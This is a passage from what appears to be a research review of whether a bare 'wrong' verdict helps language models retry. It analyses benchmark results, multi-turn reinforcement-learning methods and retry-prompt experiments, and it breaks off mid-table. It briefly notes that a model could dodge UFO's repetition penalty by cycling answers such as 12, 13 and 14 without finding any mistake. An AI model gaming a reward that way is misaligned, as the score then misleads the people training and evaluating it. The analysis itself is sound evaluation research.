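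About 24% of first submissions on HLE and 53% on SWE-Bench Pro were right, both with and without a verdict. Among the runs that began with a wrong answer, those with a verdict went on to solve the task about 34% of the time on both benchmarks. Those without a verdict did so about 12% of the time on HLE and 27% on SWE-Bench Pro.

The most likely reason is that the models had tools on SWE-Bench Pro and none on HLE. A model that can run its code can discover that a program fails without being told, whereas a model answering an expert question from memory has only its own judgement. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, similarly reports that extra compute in general appears to help most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. If tools explain the difference, a verdict is most useful when the model has no other way to test its answer.

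HealthBench's verdict condition reported a score, such as 12 out of 30 possible points, so it does not test binary feedback. Unlike "wrong", a score can show whether a revision helped. Even so, the effect of giving scores was not significant. The share of runs whose best response beat a fixed threshold rose by 15.7 percentage points with scores and 12.7 without.

The models made little use of the scores. No response earned full marks, so each score showed that points were still missing, yet 99.5% of these runs ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. In a sample of 175 HealthBench runs from both conditions, the models made 537 submissions, or about three per run, the minimum needed to trigger the repetition guard.

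### A verdict can help just by keeping the model guessing

The comparison isolates the effect of the verdict much better than the earlier experiments did. But it has no condition in which the model answers the original question from scratch each time, so it cannot show that the verdict makes retries better than fresh attempts.

Suppose a fresh attempt at a question succeeds with probability 0.1. Without a verdict, a confident model submits its first answer three times and the repetition guard ends the run, so its chance of success stays at 0.1. If the same model is told "incorrect" after each wrong answer, it can make up to nine more attempts. If it is memoryless, its chance of success within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The verdict adds 55 percentage points, but the retry gain is zero because ten independent samples would succeed equally often.

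The way the runs ended gives some evidence on whether this happened.

| Benchmark | Condition | Correct answer ended the run (%) | Repeated answers (%) | Token budget spent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | No verdict | – | 98.1 | 1.9 |
| HLE | Verdict | 50.1 | 45.3 | 4.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | No verdict | – | 92.1 | 7.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Verdict | 68.7 | 31.0 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | No verdict | – | 94.2 | 5.8 |
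| FrontierMath | Verdict | 64.7 | 30.3 | 5.0 |
| TerminalBench | No verdict | – | 65.5 | 34.5 |
| TerminalBench | Verdict | 65.8 | 21.0 | 13.2 |

The drop in repeated answers on HLE, from 98.1% to 45.3%, exaggerates the effect of the verdict. About a third of the runs without a verdict had found the right answer, and repeating a right answer three times is not a mistake.

Failed runs are easier to compare. At most 3% of the failed HLE runs used up their token budget without a verdict, compared with 9% with one. The verdict therefore kept some models searching for longer, as the guessing explanation predicts.

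On HLE, successful runs with a verdict took about 1.4 times as many submissions to reach the right answer as successful runs without one, after allowing for differences between questions. This also suggests that the verdict did not mainly help models diagnose their errors, since better diagnosis might be expected to reduce the number of submissions. But the evidence is limited, because the verdict also produced extra successes in runs that would otherwise have stopped early, and these late successes raise the average even if each diagnosis is good.

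McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from HLE, which makes guessing by elimination harder than on the full exam. Elimination could still help on questions with few plausible answers, such as those that ask for a small whole number.

The verdict mostly delayed repetition rather than preventing it. About 91% of failed HLE runs with a verdict, and 99% of those on SWE-Bench Pro, ended with at least three equivalent submissions in a row, even though the model was told each time that its answer was wrong. The stopping figures don't show why models do this.

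Some of these repeated answers may have been correct but misgraded. McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models regrade a sample of the HLE submissions and found that the original grader, GPT-4o mini, had rejected 22 of 184 correct answers. Nearly all the grader's errors came from three of the 20 questions in the sample.

On TerminalBench, more runs used up their budgets, partly because the repetition guard resets its count whenever the model runs a command between submissions. The verdict did not raise the final solve rate there, but models with a verdict made 90% of their total gain by the fifth submission, compared with the fourteenth for models without one. The average number of submissions before a success was no lower with a verdict, so a few late successes probably account for much of this difference.

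The study's data could provide the missing baseline. For each task, a model made ten first submissions across the two conditions, all before receiving any feedback. The share of tasks with at least one correct answer among these ten is close to pass@10. Subtracting that share from the share of tasks solved within ten submissions with a verdict would give the retry gain at k = 10, but McFadyen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

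### One long run or ten shorter ones

They instead compared equal token budgets, either giving a task's whole budget to one run or dividing it equally among ten independent runs. The last column shows roughly how large the total budget had to be before ten runs did better than one.

| Benchmark | One run (%) | Ten shorter runs (%) | Difference (points) | Ten runs overtake at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
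| HLE | 41.2 | 59.5 | +18.3 | 0.18 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | +2.8 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | +2.8 | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | +6.3 | 5–10 million |

McFadyen and colleagues call these two scores pass@1 and pass@10, but they count whole runs rather than single attempts from the original prompt. Each run can contain many submissions, and half of the runs include a verdict after each submission. The comparison on HLE is therefore closer to one long chat against ten shorter chats than to retries against fresh attempts.

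The scores also combine the two feedback conditions. The justification in the appendix is that the first submission comes before any feedback, but a run counts as solved if any submission within its budget is right, including those made after feedback. On HLE, about 50% of runs with a verdict and about 32% of runs without one succeeded, so the 41.2% for one run averages the two conditions and describes neither. On the other benchmarks, the final results for the two conditions differed by about 4 points or less, so combining them matters less.

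Each task has only ten runs, five with a verdict and five without, so the score for ten runs combines both kinds.

Ten shorter runs still solved more HLE questions than a single run with a verdict, 59.5% compared with 50.1%. Half of the ten shorter runs received no verdict. This suggests that starting again can produce correct answers that a model misses when it stays in one chat, even if it is told "incorrect" after each wrong answer.

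However, equal token budgets did not mean equal token use. Fewer than 5% of HLE runs in either condition used all their tokens. The rest usually ended because the repetition guard stopped them or the model found the answer. When one run stopped early, its remaining tokens went unused, while the other method went on to its next run. Part of the 18-point advantage may come only from making more attempts. A fairer test would start a new chat whenever the guard ended a run, until the token budget was used up.

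On HLE, ten fresh runs and one long run scored about the same at a total of about 177,000 tokens, and fresh runs did better with larger budgets. At the crossover, each of the ten runs had 17,700 tokens, and a single call to the model could use up to 16,000 on reasoning alone. On a question that needs long reasoning, each run had room for little more than one submission, so the comparison was close to ten fresh attempts against one chat with the same total token budget. This is evidence against a large retry gain on HLE, but it is weak because half of the long runs in that comparison had no verdict.

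On the tasks with tools, one long run did better than several shorter ones until the total budget was near its maximum. Runs limited to 1 million tokens each can't solve a problem that takes 2 million tokens of work, however many runs there are. Most of the long run's advantage probably comes from the work a model does before it submits anything. On SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, models made 90% of their gains from resubmission within three or four submissions, so long chains of retries can't have contributed much.

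The small differences at the maximum budgets need careful interpretation. Six models and 12 FrontierMath problems make 72 model-problem pairs, and the gain from ten shorter runs is two pairs. McFadyen and colleagues add that the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

HealthBench showed the largest rise, from 50.1% with one run to 78.4% with ten, but its grader, GPT-4o mini, was unreliable. Compared with two stronger graders, it scored 17% of responses more than 0.20 too high and 18% more than 0.20 too low, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The measure counts a task as solved if the best response passes the threshold, so it favours responses that the grader overrates. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions, but that would be true of an average, not of this measure. If grading errors were independent, a response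 that deserved 0.2 less than the threshold would have about an 84% chance of passing at least once in ten gradings. The errors cluster on particular conversations, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but it could still account for part of the rise.

### Longer sessions and newer models

Later work suggests that one long run can lose its advantage over several shorter ones as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compared their progress with repeated independent sampling. It measured quality on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Repeated sampling gains exactly 400 points each time the budget grows tenfold, because the best of ten times as many independent samples beats the best of the original set with those odds. The agents kept improving,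 but their gains per tenfold increase eventually shrank, and beyond a certain length, splitting the same total budget across several shorter sessions worked better.

One reason may be that a long conversation, unlike a fresh chat, preserves the model's decision to stop. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents writing code for graphics chips that repeatedly declared their work optimal and then waited, even after they were restarted and prompted to continue. The restarted agents resumed the conversations in which they had decided to stop, and mostly decided to stop again.

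Returning to an earlier point in a run can work less well than starting over. *Returning to Development States* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a million tokens per trial on five TerminalBench tasks. Three fresh attempts solved the task in 17 of 25 trials, while one attempt followed by up to two new branches from its saved states solved it in six. The gap was smaller on one task, where branching rescued 67% of failed first attempts. The branches started from saved files and partial work, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a correctness verdict.

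In McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models tended to gain less from dividing the budget. Of the 15 pairs formed by six models, the newer model gained less in 13 on TerminalBench, 12 on FrontierMath, 11 each on HLE and HealthBench, and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro. None of these trends would be statistically significant by itself, but all five point in the same direction.

Higher starting scores explain some of this, since a model that already solves most tasks in one run has less to gain from nine more. But they cannot explain why GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten shorter runs than with one long run, or why Opus 4.6 also solved fewer tasks that way on TerminalBench. A better explanation is that the newer models could keep making progress in a long run after the point where a run with a tenth of the budget would have ended.

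On HLE, newer models also tended to gain less from resubmitting when they received no verdict. The newer model gained less in 11 of the 15 pairs of models. With a verdict, there was almost no trend, as the newer model gained less in eight pairs and more in seven. Even the most recent models seem to have needed outside confirmation that an answer was wrong, although with only six models the pattern could be a coincidence.

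All these results come from one software setup. A different rule for ending repetitive runs could change both the value of the verdict and the advantage of starting again. On HLE, letting the model continue after three equivalent answers might have produced more late successes in the long chats, or only more repeats of the same wrong answer.

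## Training models to retry after "wrong"

The frontier agents in the UK government tests usually ended a failed run by giving the same answer several times, even when the software marked it wrong each time. Their training may partly explain this. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and in its simplest form this training never gives the model a second attempt.

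### What single-answer training leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring attempts more likely. One common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem. If 12 of 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.75, so the software makes the 12 right answers more likely and the four wrong ones less likely. Another algorithm, PPO, compares each attempt's score with one predicted by a second learned model.

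Single-answer training ends every conversation after the first answer, so the model never receives the reply "wrong" or a reward for responding well to it. The model's behavior after a rejection comes from other training or is a side effect of single-answer training.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, argue that one side effect of training is repetition, because it concentrates probability on fewer answers. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are the same, which equals the sum of the squared answer probabilities. For the earlier puzzle, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.38. If training changed these to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it would rise to 0.815. A model that doesn't react to feedback therefore repeats itself more as its answers become less varied.

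Their measurements fit this account. They told models to try again after wrong answers and measured the share of answers that were new. After reinforcement learning, that share fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion. In their own single-answer training run, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times on nearly 70% of the problems it failed.

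That 70% is not evidence that the rejections made matters worse, because a memoryless model could produce the same figure. If it gave the same wrong answer 93% of the time, it would give that answer five times in a row in 70% of conversations, since 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70. It would repeat itself just as often in fresh chats, so its retry gain would be zero.

Excluding rejected answers helps most when one wrong answer dominates, so it is also more valuable when a model's probabilities are concentrated. Single-answer training may therefore produce models that make little use of "wrong" but would benefit greatly from learning to use it.

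### What multi-turn training changes

Multi-turn training continues the conversation after a wrong answer. Before each retry, the model sees the question, its earlier attempts and a message that the last one failed. The message varies between studies. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) used "Your previous answer is wrong. Try alternatives and refine your answer", followed by the number of attempts left.

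The software trains the model only on the tokens the model wrote, since the retry messages come from outside. It can reinforce every answer in a successful conversation or only the last one. If it reinforces every answer and the model succeeds on the third turn, the two earlier wrong answers also become more likely.

The designer must also decide how much to reward a right answer on a later attempt. The next table compares four rules, all of which give a right first answer a reward of 1.

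| Turn of the first right answer | No discount | Linear | Logarithmic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Chung and colleagues chose not to use a discount because the model then loses no reward by using its early attempts to explore. A steep discount favours getting the first answer right, which could raise pass@k as much as it raises sequential success.

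Under all four rules, repeating a rejected answer earns no reward, because the conversation continues only after a wrong answer. Chung and colleagues contrast this with SCoRe, an earlier method that trains models to correct themselves without being told whether their first answer was right. This gives the model a strong incentive to repeat its first answer, and SCoRe needs a carefully tuned two-stage procedure to prevent that.

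### A second attempt worth seven points

Chung and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, a small maths model, on the same 8,000 questions. One copy got a single attempt at each question, and the other got between one and five, chosen at random each time. They tested both copies on five maths benchmarks and sent a retry message after each wrong answer.

| Training | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within two (%) | Share of first failures fixed on the second attempt (%) |
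|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 42.3 | 43.2 | 1.6 |
| Up to five attempts | 45.6 | 52.5 | 12.7 |

Both copies took the same retry test, so the comparison shows that training changed what happened after a rejection. But Chung and colleagues do not report pass@2 for either copy, and the second copy may simply have given more varied answers.

Independent attempts could easily have added seven points. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 28% of the problems, and always gets the same result on the rest, a fresh second attempt adds 0.28 × 0.25 = 7 percentage points. But the third and fourth attempts would then add about 5 more, whereas the trained model gained only 1.3, reaching 53.8% after four attempts. The sharp drop suggests that the model learned to make one useful revision, and that its later revisions seldom helped. If so, fresh attempts might have solved more problems than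 the retries by the fourth attempt.

In one printed dialogue showing such a revision, the model has to find a number c and writes down two candidates, 140/3 and 14, during its first attempt. It answers 140/3, is told that this is wrong, and then correctly answers 14. Its second reply includes an apology and a claim that it rechecked its work, but eliminating 140/3 would have produced the same answer.

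Training with extra attempts did little to improve first answers. In a separate comparison that allowed one attempt per problem, the copy trained with multiple attempts averaged 45.4%, against 43.5% for the copy trained with single attempts. Its lead came from two small benchmarks, where it solved two more AIME problems and four more AMC problems. It solved ten fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500.

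### "Let's try again" as the only feedback

Liu, Wang and colleagues call their method Unary Feedback as Observation, or UFO. "Unary" means the model gets only one kind of feedback, a generic message such as "Let's try again", because a right answer ends the conversation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and four other small models with PPO on competition-style maths problems, usually with up to five turns per problem.

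The reward combines an exponential discount with a repetition penalty. If a conversation lasts T turns and contains E different answers, the penalty is λ(1 − E/T), where λ sets its strength. The penalty is 0.8λ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones. During training, the share of answers that were new rose from about 80% to over 90%.

That rise is weak evidence that the model learned from rejection, because the penalty directly encourages varied answers. A model could avoid the penalty by answering 12, then 13, then 14, without finding any mistake.

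On the maths problems, the 3B model's five-turn success rate was 88.5% with UFO, up from 79.7% with single-answer training. The gains for the five models ranged from 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points. The headline gain of up to 14% comes from comparing the two kinds of training at several stages of a run.

This headline comparison changes both the model and the way it is tested. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the UFO model with five turns of feedback and the single-answer model with five independent samples (pass@5). The gain could therefore come from the feedback, or from training that would also have improved the model's independent attempts.

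In other tests, every model got five turns, and UFO's best score was more than 6% higher, in relative terms, than that of single-answer training. This is a fairer test of the training method, but the retry gain can't be calculated because pass@5 is missing for the UFO model.

The evidence is mixed on whether UFO models give better first answers. In one comparison, they are ahead even with a single turn, which would mean that some of the improvement doesn't come from retrying. In another, in the appendix, performance is similar at one turn and the gap widens with more turns. A learned ability to retry would produce this second pattern, but more varied answers would too.

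#### Does the message matter?

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared "try again" with a blank message. When the model saw the feedback in both training and testing, its best success rate was over 8% higher than with blank messages. This suggests the message helps, but the blank condition may not have hidden the verdict. Since a right answer always ended the conversation, a model trained with blank messages could learn that any further turn meant its last answer was wrong. The experiment may therefore measure the value of telling the model explicitly that it was wrong.

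A second version gave feedback only in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe an improvement there too, and take it as a sign that multi-turn training makes the model better at reasoning in general. But the project's web page, *UFO*, reports that feedback in training alone brought no improvement in the same comparison. If the web page is right, the trained model depends on seeing the feedback message, which would be better evidence that it uses the rejection.

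#### More room to work

Some of the gains may also come from giving the model more room to work through a problem. The prompts in the printed dialogues limit each response to 100 words, so the model can write up to 500 words of connected working over five turns in one chat, whereas each fresh attempt starts over.

In one successful dialogue, the problem is to find the sum of all positive whole numbers n for which (n + 18)/n is a whole number. The model first answers "18 and 1". After one rejection it lists all six divisors of 18, and after a second it adds them to get 39. The extra turns let the model finish a calculation that its first two answers had left incomplete. It might also have finished in a fresh attempt with a 300-word limit, without any verdict.

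Another dialogue looks more like a new diagnosis. The question describes a matrix with an unknown entry X and gives "the answer" as 17, without saying what 17 refers to. The model first objects that the question is inconsistent. After the rejection, it takes 17 to be the determinant, and on the third turn it gets X = 2, which the checker accepts. Liu, Wang and colleagues class this as a failure because the model also writes down a wrong inverse matrix. But the rejection prompted the model to reinterpret the question, and merely ruling out an answer would not explain that.

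#### Limits on multiple-choice questions

Models trained with UFO did not fully learn to avoid repeating rejected options. The trained 3B model solved 85.2% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, within five turns. A model that never repeated a rejected option would have solved all of them within four. Each question has only three wrong options, so a model that answered wrongly five times must have repeated itself at least twice, unless the checker could not read some of its answers.

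On GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions also normally have four options, the same model reached 52.3%. If the prompts listed the options, five random guesses would have included the right one 76% of the time. The model was trained on open-ended maths problems, which have many possible answers, so it may never have learned to work through a short list of options.

### The match between eight turns and pass@8

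In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, a separate team (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) objected to UFO's mismatched comparison. They trained single-answer and multi-turn versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested each with eight independent attempts and with eight turns of feedback.

Their multi-turn training used three reward schemes:

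| Scheme | Answers the software updates | Reward for a late success |
|---|---|---|
| UACR | All | Full |
| ULCR | Only the last | Full |
| UADR | All | Logarithmic discount |

The single-answer model's pass@8 was similar to its 8-turn accuracy. The multi-turn models were about as accurate as the single-answer model over eight turns, but their pass@8 was clearly lower under UACR and ULCR. The discount in UADR narrowed that gap. Liu, Song and colleagues conclude that earlier wrong answers add little to later right ones, and that single-answer training is enough for such problems.

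They also give a theoretical reason, which is that failed working should contribute little beyond ruling out one answer. A maths question contains all the information needed to answer it, so the solver can simply redo the calculation. This applies to an ideal solver, but a real model can misread a question the same way every time, so a reason to reread it may help.

Liu, Song and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in testing, where the eight "independent" attempts are nearly identical and pass@8 is close to the accuracy of a single answer. The match for the single-answer model would otherwise be the clearest reported case of binary retries and fresh attempts performing equally well.

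If so, the match would show that the model barely benefited from being asked again, not that retries work as well as eight varied attempts, which could well have scored higher. Suppose the first answer is right on 85% of the 1,319 test problems. At temperature 0, pass@8 is then also about 85%. If 8-turn accuracy is within a point of that, seven retries fixed at most 13 of the 198 wrong first answers.

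Even if the eight attempts did vary, the scores could also match because they are close to the ceiling. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the same 3B model solved 93.0% of GSM8K problems within five attempts after single-answer training on other maths problems, and 95.3% with UFO. At 95%, only about 66 test problems remain unsolved. A retry method that solved a tenth of those would raise the score by half a point, which is about the size of the sampling error.

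Temperature seems the more likely of the two explanations. With eight varied attempts at school maths, the multi-turn models should also have been near the ceiling, yet their pass@8 was clearly lower than their 8-turn accuracy. This makes more sense if pass@8 was in effect the accuracy of the first answer. It also explains why the discount helped, since it rewards right first answers.

On this reading, the multi-turn models started with weaker first answers and used their retries to catch up. They corrected more mistakes but solved no more problems overall. The retry message covered both incorrect answers and answers in the wrong form, so some corrections may have changed only the format.

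Liu, Song and colleagues were surprised that updating all the answers worked better than updating only the last, even though it reinforces wrong answers in successful conversations. A possible reason is that in failed conversations it discourages all eight answers instead of only the last.

The two teams disagree less than you would expect from their papers' titles. UFO's advantage over single-answer training was 8.8 points on competition-style problems but only 2.3 on GSM8K, so a test on GSM8K alone would probably have missed most of the benefit, whatever caused it.

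### Giving each attempt its own credit

In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) study which attempt to reward. They aim to maximise Verification@K, their name for sequential success at K.

The simplest method gives the whole conversation one score. Suppose the model holds 20 conversations about a problem, with up to two attempts in each. It succeeds on the first attempt in 12 of them and on the second in four of the other eight. These four conversations get full credit, so training also reinforces their wrong first answers.

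Scoring each attempt separately avoids this. The software compares first attempts only with other first attempts, and second attempts only with other second attempts. But this puts too much weight on the first. In the notation used earlier, the chance of success within two attempts is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂).

A small increase in h₁ raises the chance of success within two attempts by (1 − h₂) times that increase, because a better first attempt matters only if the second would have failed. Likewise, a small increase in h₂ raises it by (1 − h₁) times that increase. The training data already includes the factor (1 − h₁), since a conversation reaches a second attempt only if the first failed, but the software has to add the factor (1 − h₂).

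The calibrated method, CAL-GRPO, multiplies the credit for each attempt by the estimated chance that all later attempts fail. In the example, half of the second attempts succeed, so first attempts get a weight of 0.5 and second attempts a weight of 1. As retries improve, the weight on first attempts falls further.

Ildiz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, allowing up to two attempts per problem. CAL-GRPO solved the most test problems within two attempts, and its advantage came mainly from second attempts. Separate scoring without the weights did better than CAL-GRPO on first attempts and used the fewest attempts overall.

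The retry gain depends on h₂, the success rate on second attempts after a first failure. Comparing h₂ between two models can be misleading because each model fails on different problems. A model with better first attempts leaves harder problems for its second attempts.

The earlier two-group example shows how large this effect can be. With a success chance of 0.8 on easy problems and 0.1 on hard ones, h₂ is 0.227. If training raises the chance on easy problems to 0.95 for every attempt, fewer easy problems remain after the first attempt and h₂ drops to 0.145, although no attempt has become worse. Part of CAL-GRPO's lead on second attempts could therefore arise because its weaker first attempts left more easy problems unsolved. Its higher total score is more reliable, although it comes from a single training run.

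The total still needs to be compared with a pass@2 baseline, which Ildiz and colleagues do not provide. They used a temperature of 0.6, so fresh attempts would have varied. They also limited each attempt to 512 tokens, which is short for competition maths. If a first attempt reached the limit, the second could build on its unfinished working, as in the UFO dialogues.

The theory behind the method doesn't require the model to learn anything from its wrong answers. The proof that CAL-GRPO optimises the right goal assumes that a retry depends on the question and the number of earlier attempts, but not on what those attempts contained. *ReAPO* makes a similar assumption, that earlier attempts affect later success only by having failed, and describes it as overly conservative. These assumptions make the calculations manageable, but in practice the model can still read its earlier answers.

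Even under this assumption, retries can beat fresh attempts. A model could learn to try algebra first and a numerical search second, without working out why the first attempt failed. Fresh attempts can't follow such an order, because each starts from the same prompt with no sign that another approach has failed.

### Which models learned to use a rejection

The clearest evidence comes from an artificial task by Ildiz and colleagues. The model writes a sequence of numbered states that must reach a goal by the shortest route. One of the two states just before the goal is a trap, chosen at random and kept the same for both attempts. A first attempt therefore has about an even chance of success, and two independent attempts include a success at most 1 − (1/2)² = 75% of the time.

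Training stalled near 75% and then improved further, with CAL-GRPO getting past that level sooner than the other two methods. Independent guessing could not have passed that level, however good or varied the guesses, so the model must have learned to behave differently after a failure, for example by always taking one route first and the other on the retry. This is answer exclusion with two options. It shows that training on pass/fail verdicts can produce a positive retry gain, though in a task far simpler than a maths problem.

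For realistic tasks, the best way to deal with differing failures is to start both models from the same failure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* by inserting a wrong action into a run and letting models continue from there. On DeepCoder-MT, a programming benchmark, multi-turn reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 22.9% to 38.5%. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid safely, the rate rose from 38.6% to 51.3%.

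The improvement was specific to errors. After an inserted error, the trained model chose the better next step about two thirds of the time. In ordinary situations, it did so less than half the time (46.8% on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake). Better guessing in general would have helped in both situations, so the model had learned something about recovering from errors. But in these tasks the model sees much more than a verdict, such as test results or its position in the game, so the finding may not carry over to a model that is told only "wrong".

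The studies with a bare verdict leave the key comparison incomplete:

| Study | Single-answer model, fresh attempts | Single-answer model, retries | Retry-trained model, fresh attempts | Retry-trained model, retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | First attempt only | Yes | First attempt only | Yes |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | First attempt only | Yes |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 |
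| Ildiz and colleagues, MATH | No | No | First attempt only | Yes |

The last two columns together would give the retry gain of a retry-trained model, but no study measured both with several fresh attempts at a temperature high enough for the attempts to vary. Work on software agents has the same gap. *FC-SWE* (2026), which trains coding agents to recover from failed attempts, does warn that its multi-attempt scores measure recovery with a checker's help and are not pass@k.

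Among the maths results, the experiment by Chung and colleagues comes closest to showing that a model can learn to use rejection. Their multi-attempt copy fixed eight times as large a share of its first failures as the other copy, though the two had similar first-attempt scores. UFO's gains probably come partly from the same ability and partly from better first answers, variety encouraged by the penalty and extra room to work. The GSM8K match gives no sign that the single-answer model used rejection, and the MATH results for CAL-GRPO could be explained with or without it.

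## Experiments that change what a retry contains

Some experiments involve no further training and change only the text the model sees before a retry. In a chat, that text usually contains the old answer, a verdict on it and some new wording, such as a request to take more care. Yen and colleagues' retry prompt added all three, so Sonnet's gain could have come from any of them.

### Guidance that works before anything has failed

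*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested a small code model that writes Python programs to control a simulated robot arm. The arm had to lift a cube or stack one cube on another. In each of 700 scenes, the model got a first attempt and up to five retries, with the scene reset to its starting state each time. The retry prompts did not show the failed program.

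They compared four kinds of prompt:

- Resampling gave no feedback.
- Compiled feedback depended on the failure. A simple program labelled what went wrong and looked up a short text for that label. If the arm had lifted the cube and then let go, for example, the text told the model not to open the gripper after lifting.
- The fixed template gave the same advice after every failure on a task, whatever had gone wrong.
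- Static guidance gave the fixed template's advice from the first attempt onwards.

| Prompt | Solved on first attempt (%) | Solved within six (%) | Tokens per solved scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 19.3 | 73.1 | 3,623 |
| Compiled feedback | 19.3 | 89.6 | 2,578 |
| Fixed template | 19.3 | 90.1 | 2,564 |
| Static guidance | 36.9 | 92.4 | 2,087 |

Compiled feedback added 16.5 points over resampling, but the gain seems to have come from the advice rather than from telling the model that it had failed. The fixed template, which ignored what had gone wrong, did just as well. Static guidance, given before any failure, scored 2.9 points higher than compiled feedback (95% interval 0.0 to 5.7), though the difference is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

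The static prompt does not depend on earlier attempts, so its six runs are in effect fresh attempts, and 92.4% is a pass@6 score for a better prompt. Similarly, if the retry message in a chat includes "check each step", some of the retry gain may come from words that would have helped just as much in the original question.

A second experiment supports this reading. On 252 stored failures, the model succeeded within five retries in 85.3% of cases with compiled feedback and 68.3% with resampling. When Aphale and Singh replaced the feedback with text about a different kind of failure on the same task, the rate was 86.1%. The interval for the difference (accurate minus mismatched feedback) runs from −6.3 to +4.8 points, so accurate feedback might still raise the rate by a few points.

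First-attempt success nearly doubled with the static prompt, even though the prompt included a header stating, before the model had attempted anything, that "attempt 0" had failed. It is unclear which part of the prompt caused the increase, because it changed the general instruction as well as adding advice.

Extra text can also reduce recovery. In an earlier version of the experiment, generic instructions about as long as the feedback lowered recovery by 29.8 points compared with resampling (interval −37.7 to −21.8). The prompt in that version told the model to follow a "repair plan", which may have made the generic instructions more distracting. On another task, the arm had to grip a nut by its rim, but the compiled feedback said to grip objects at the centre. Recovery was 82.5% with this feedback, compared with 97.5% with resampling.

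### The verdict without the old answer

None of the main robot conditions contained a bare verdict, but Li and Li tested one in their experiments on Lean proofs. They took a failed proof for each problem and gave the model four independent attempts with each of several prompts. Every prompt in the table included "Produce a correct, complete proof." The failure notice told the model that it had tried to prove the theorem before and that the proof "did not verify".

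| Added to the instruction | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the model's own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |
| Notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| Notice, own failed proof and error message | 40 | 12 |

The prompt containing the notice and the model's own failed proof most closely resembles "wrong, try again" in a chat. It scored lower than the instruction alone, by 16.2 points for Qwen (interval −22.8 to −9.6) and 14.6 points for DeepSeek-Prover (−20.4 to −8.8).

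The notice accounts for part of Qwen's loss. Adding it without the old proof lowered Qwen's score by 7.2 points (−12.6 to −2.4) but barely changed DeepSeek-Prover's. Adding the model's own proof then lowered Qwen's score by another 9.0 points and DeepSeek-Prover's by 15.3.

A failed proof of a different theorem did not cause this drop, so a longer prompt cannot explain it. Similarly, Verma found that showing small coding models their own failed programs hurt most of them. Two solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect, with any change limited to about 3.5 points either way.

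Qwen's loss from seeing its old proof came mostly from 50 problems where the failed proof used the obsolete Lean 3 syntax. Qwen tended to copy this syntax, which the checker rejects. The loss was 26.0 points on those problems and 1.7 on the other 117, few of which Qwen solved either way. The error message helped mainly by pointing out the obsolete syntax. A model with a less obvious recurring mistake might lose less from seeing its old answer and gain less from the error message. However, DeepSeek-Prover lost more than Qwen even though its failed proofs used the current syntax.

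These results don't show what the verdict adds once the old answer is visible, because the main conditions always include both. Li and Li also turned off Qwen's extended reasoning, which left it little room to work out why a proof had failed. A model that reasons at length before answering might make better use of the same prompt.

### What a repair agent remembers

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, ran a similar comparison on real software. An agent using GPT-5.4 mini made six separate attempts at each of 75 bugs from public Python projects, and 181 attempts failed. After each failure, the agent retried from the original code under five conditions:

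- NONE repeated the original prompt, so the retry was a fresh attempt.
- HISTORY added a shortened transcript of the failed attempt and its final test output.
- REFLECT added a lesson that the same model had written from that transcript, with the suspected cause and next steps.
- SIGNAL added an automatic digest of the failing tests, the error lines and the files the agent had changed.
- BOTH added the lesson and the digest.

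In the first four columns of the table, a retry counts as a success if it passes the tests that reveal the bug. In the last column, it must also not break other tests that the official fix passes.

| Condition | Fixed (%) | Difference from NONE (points) | 95% interval | Difference with other tests included |
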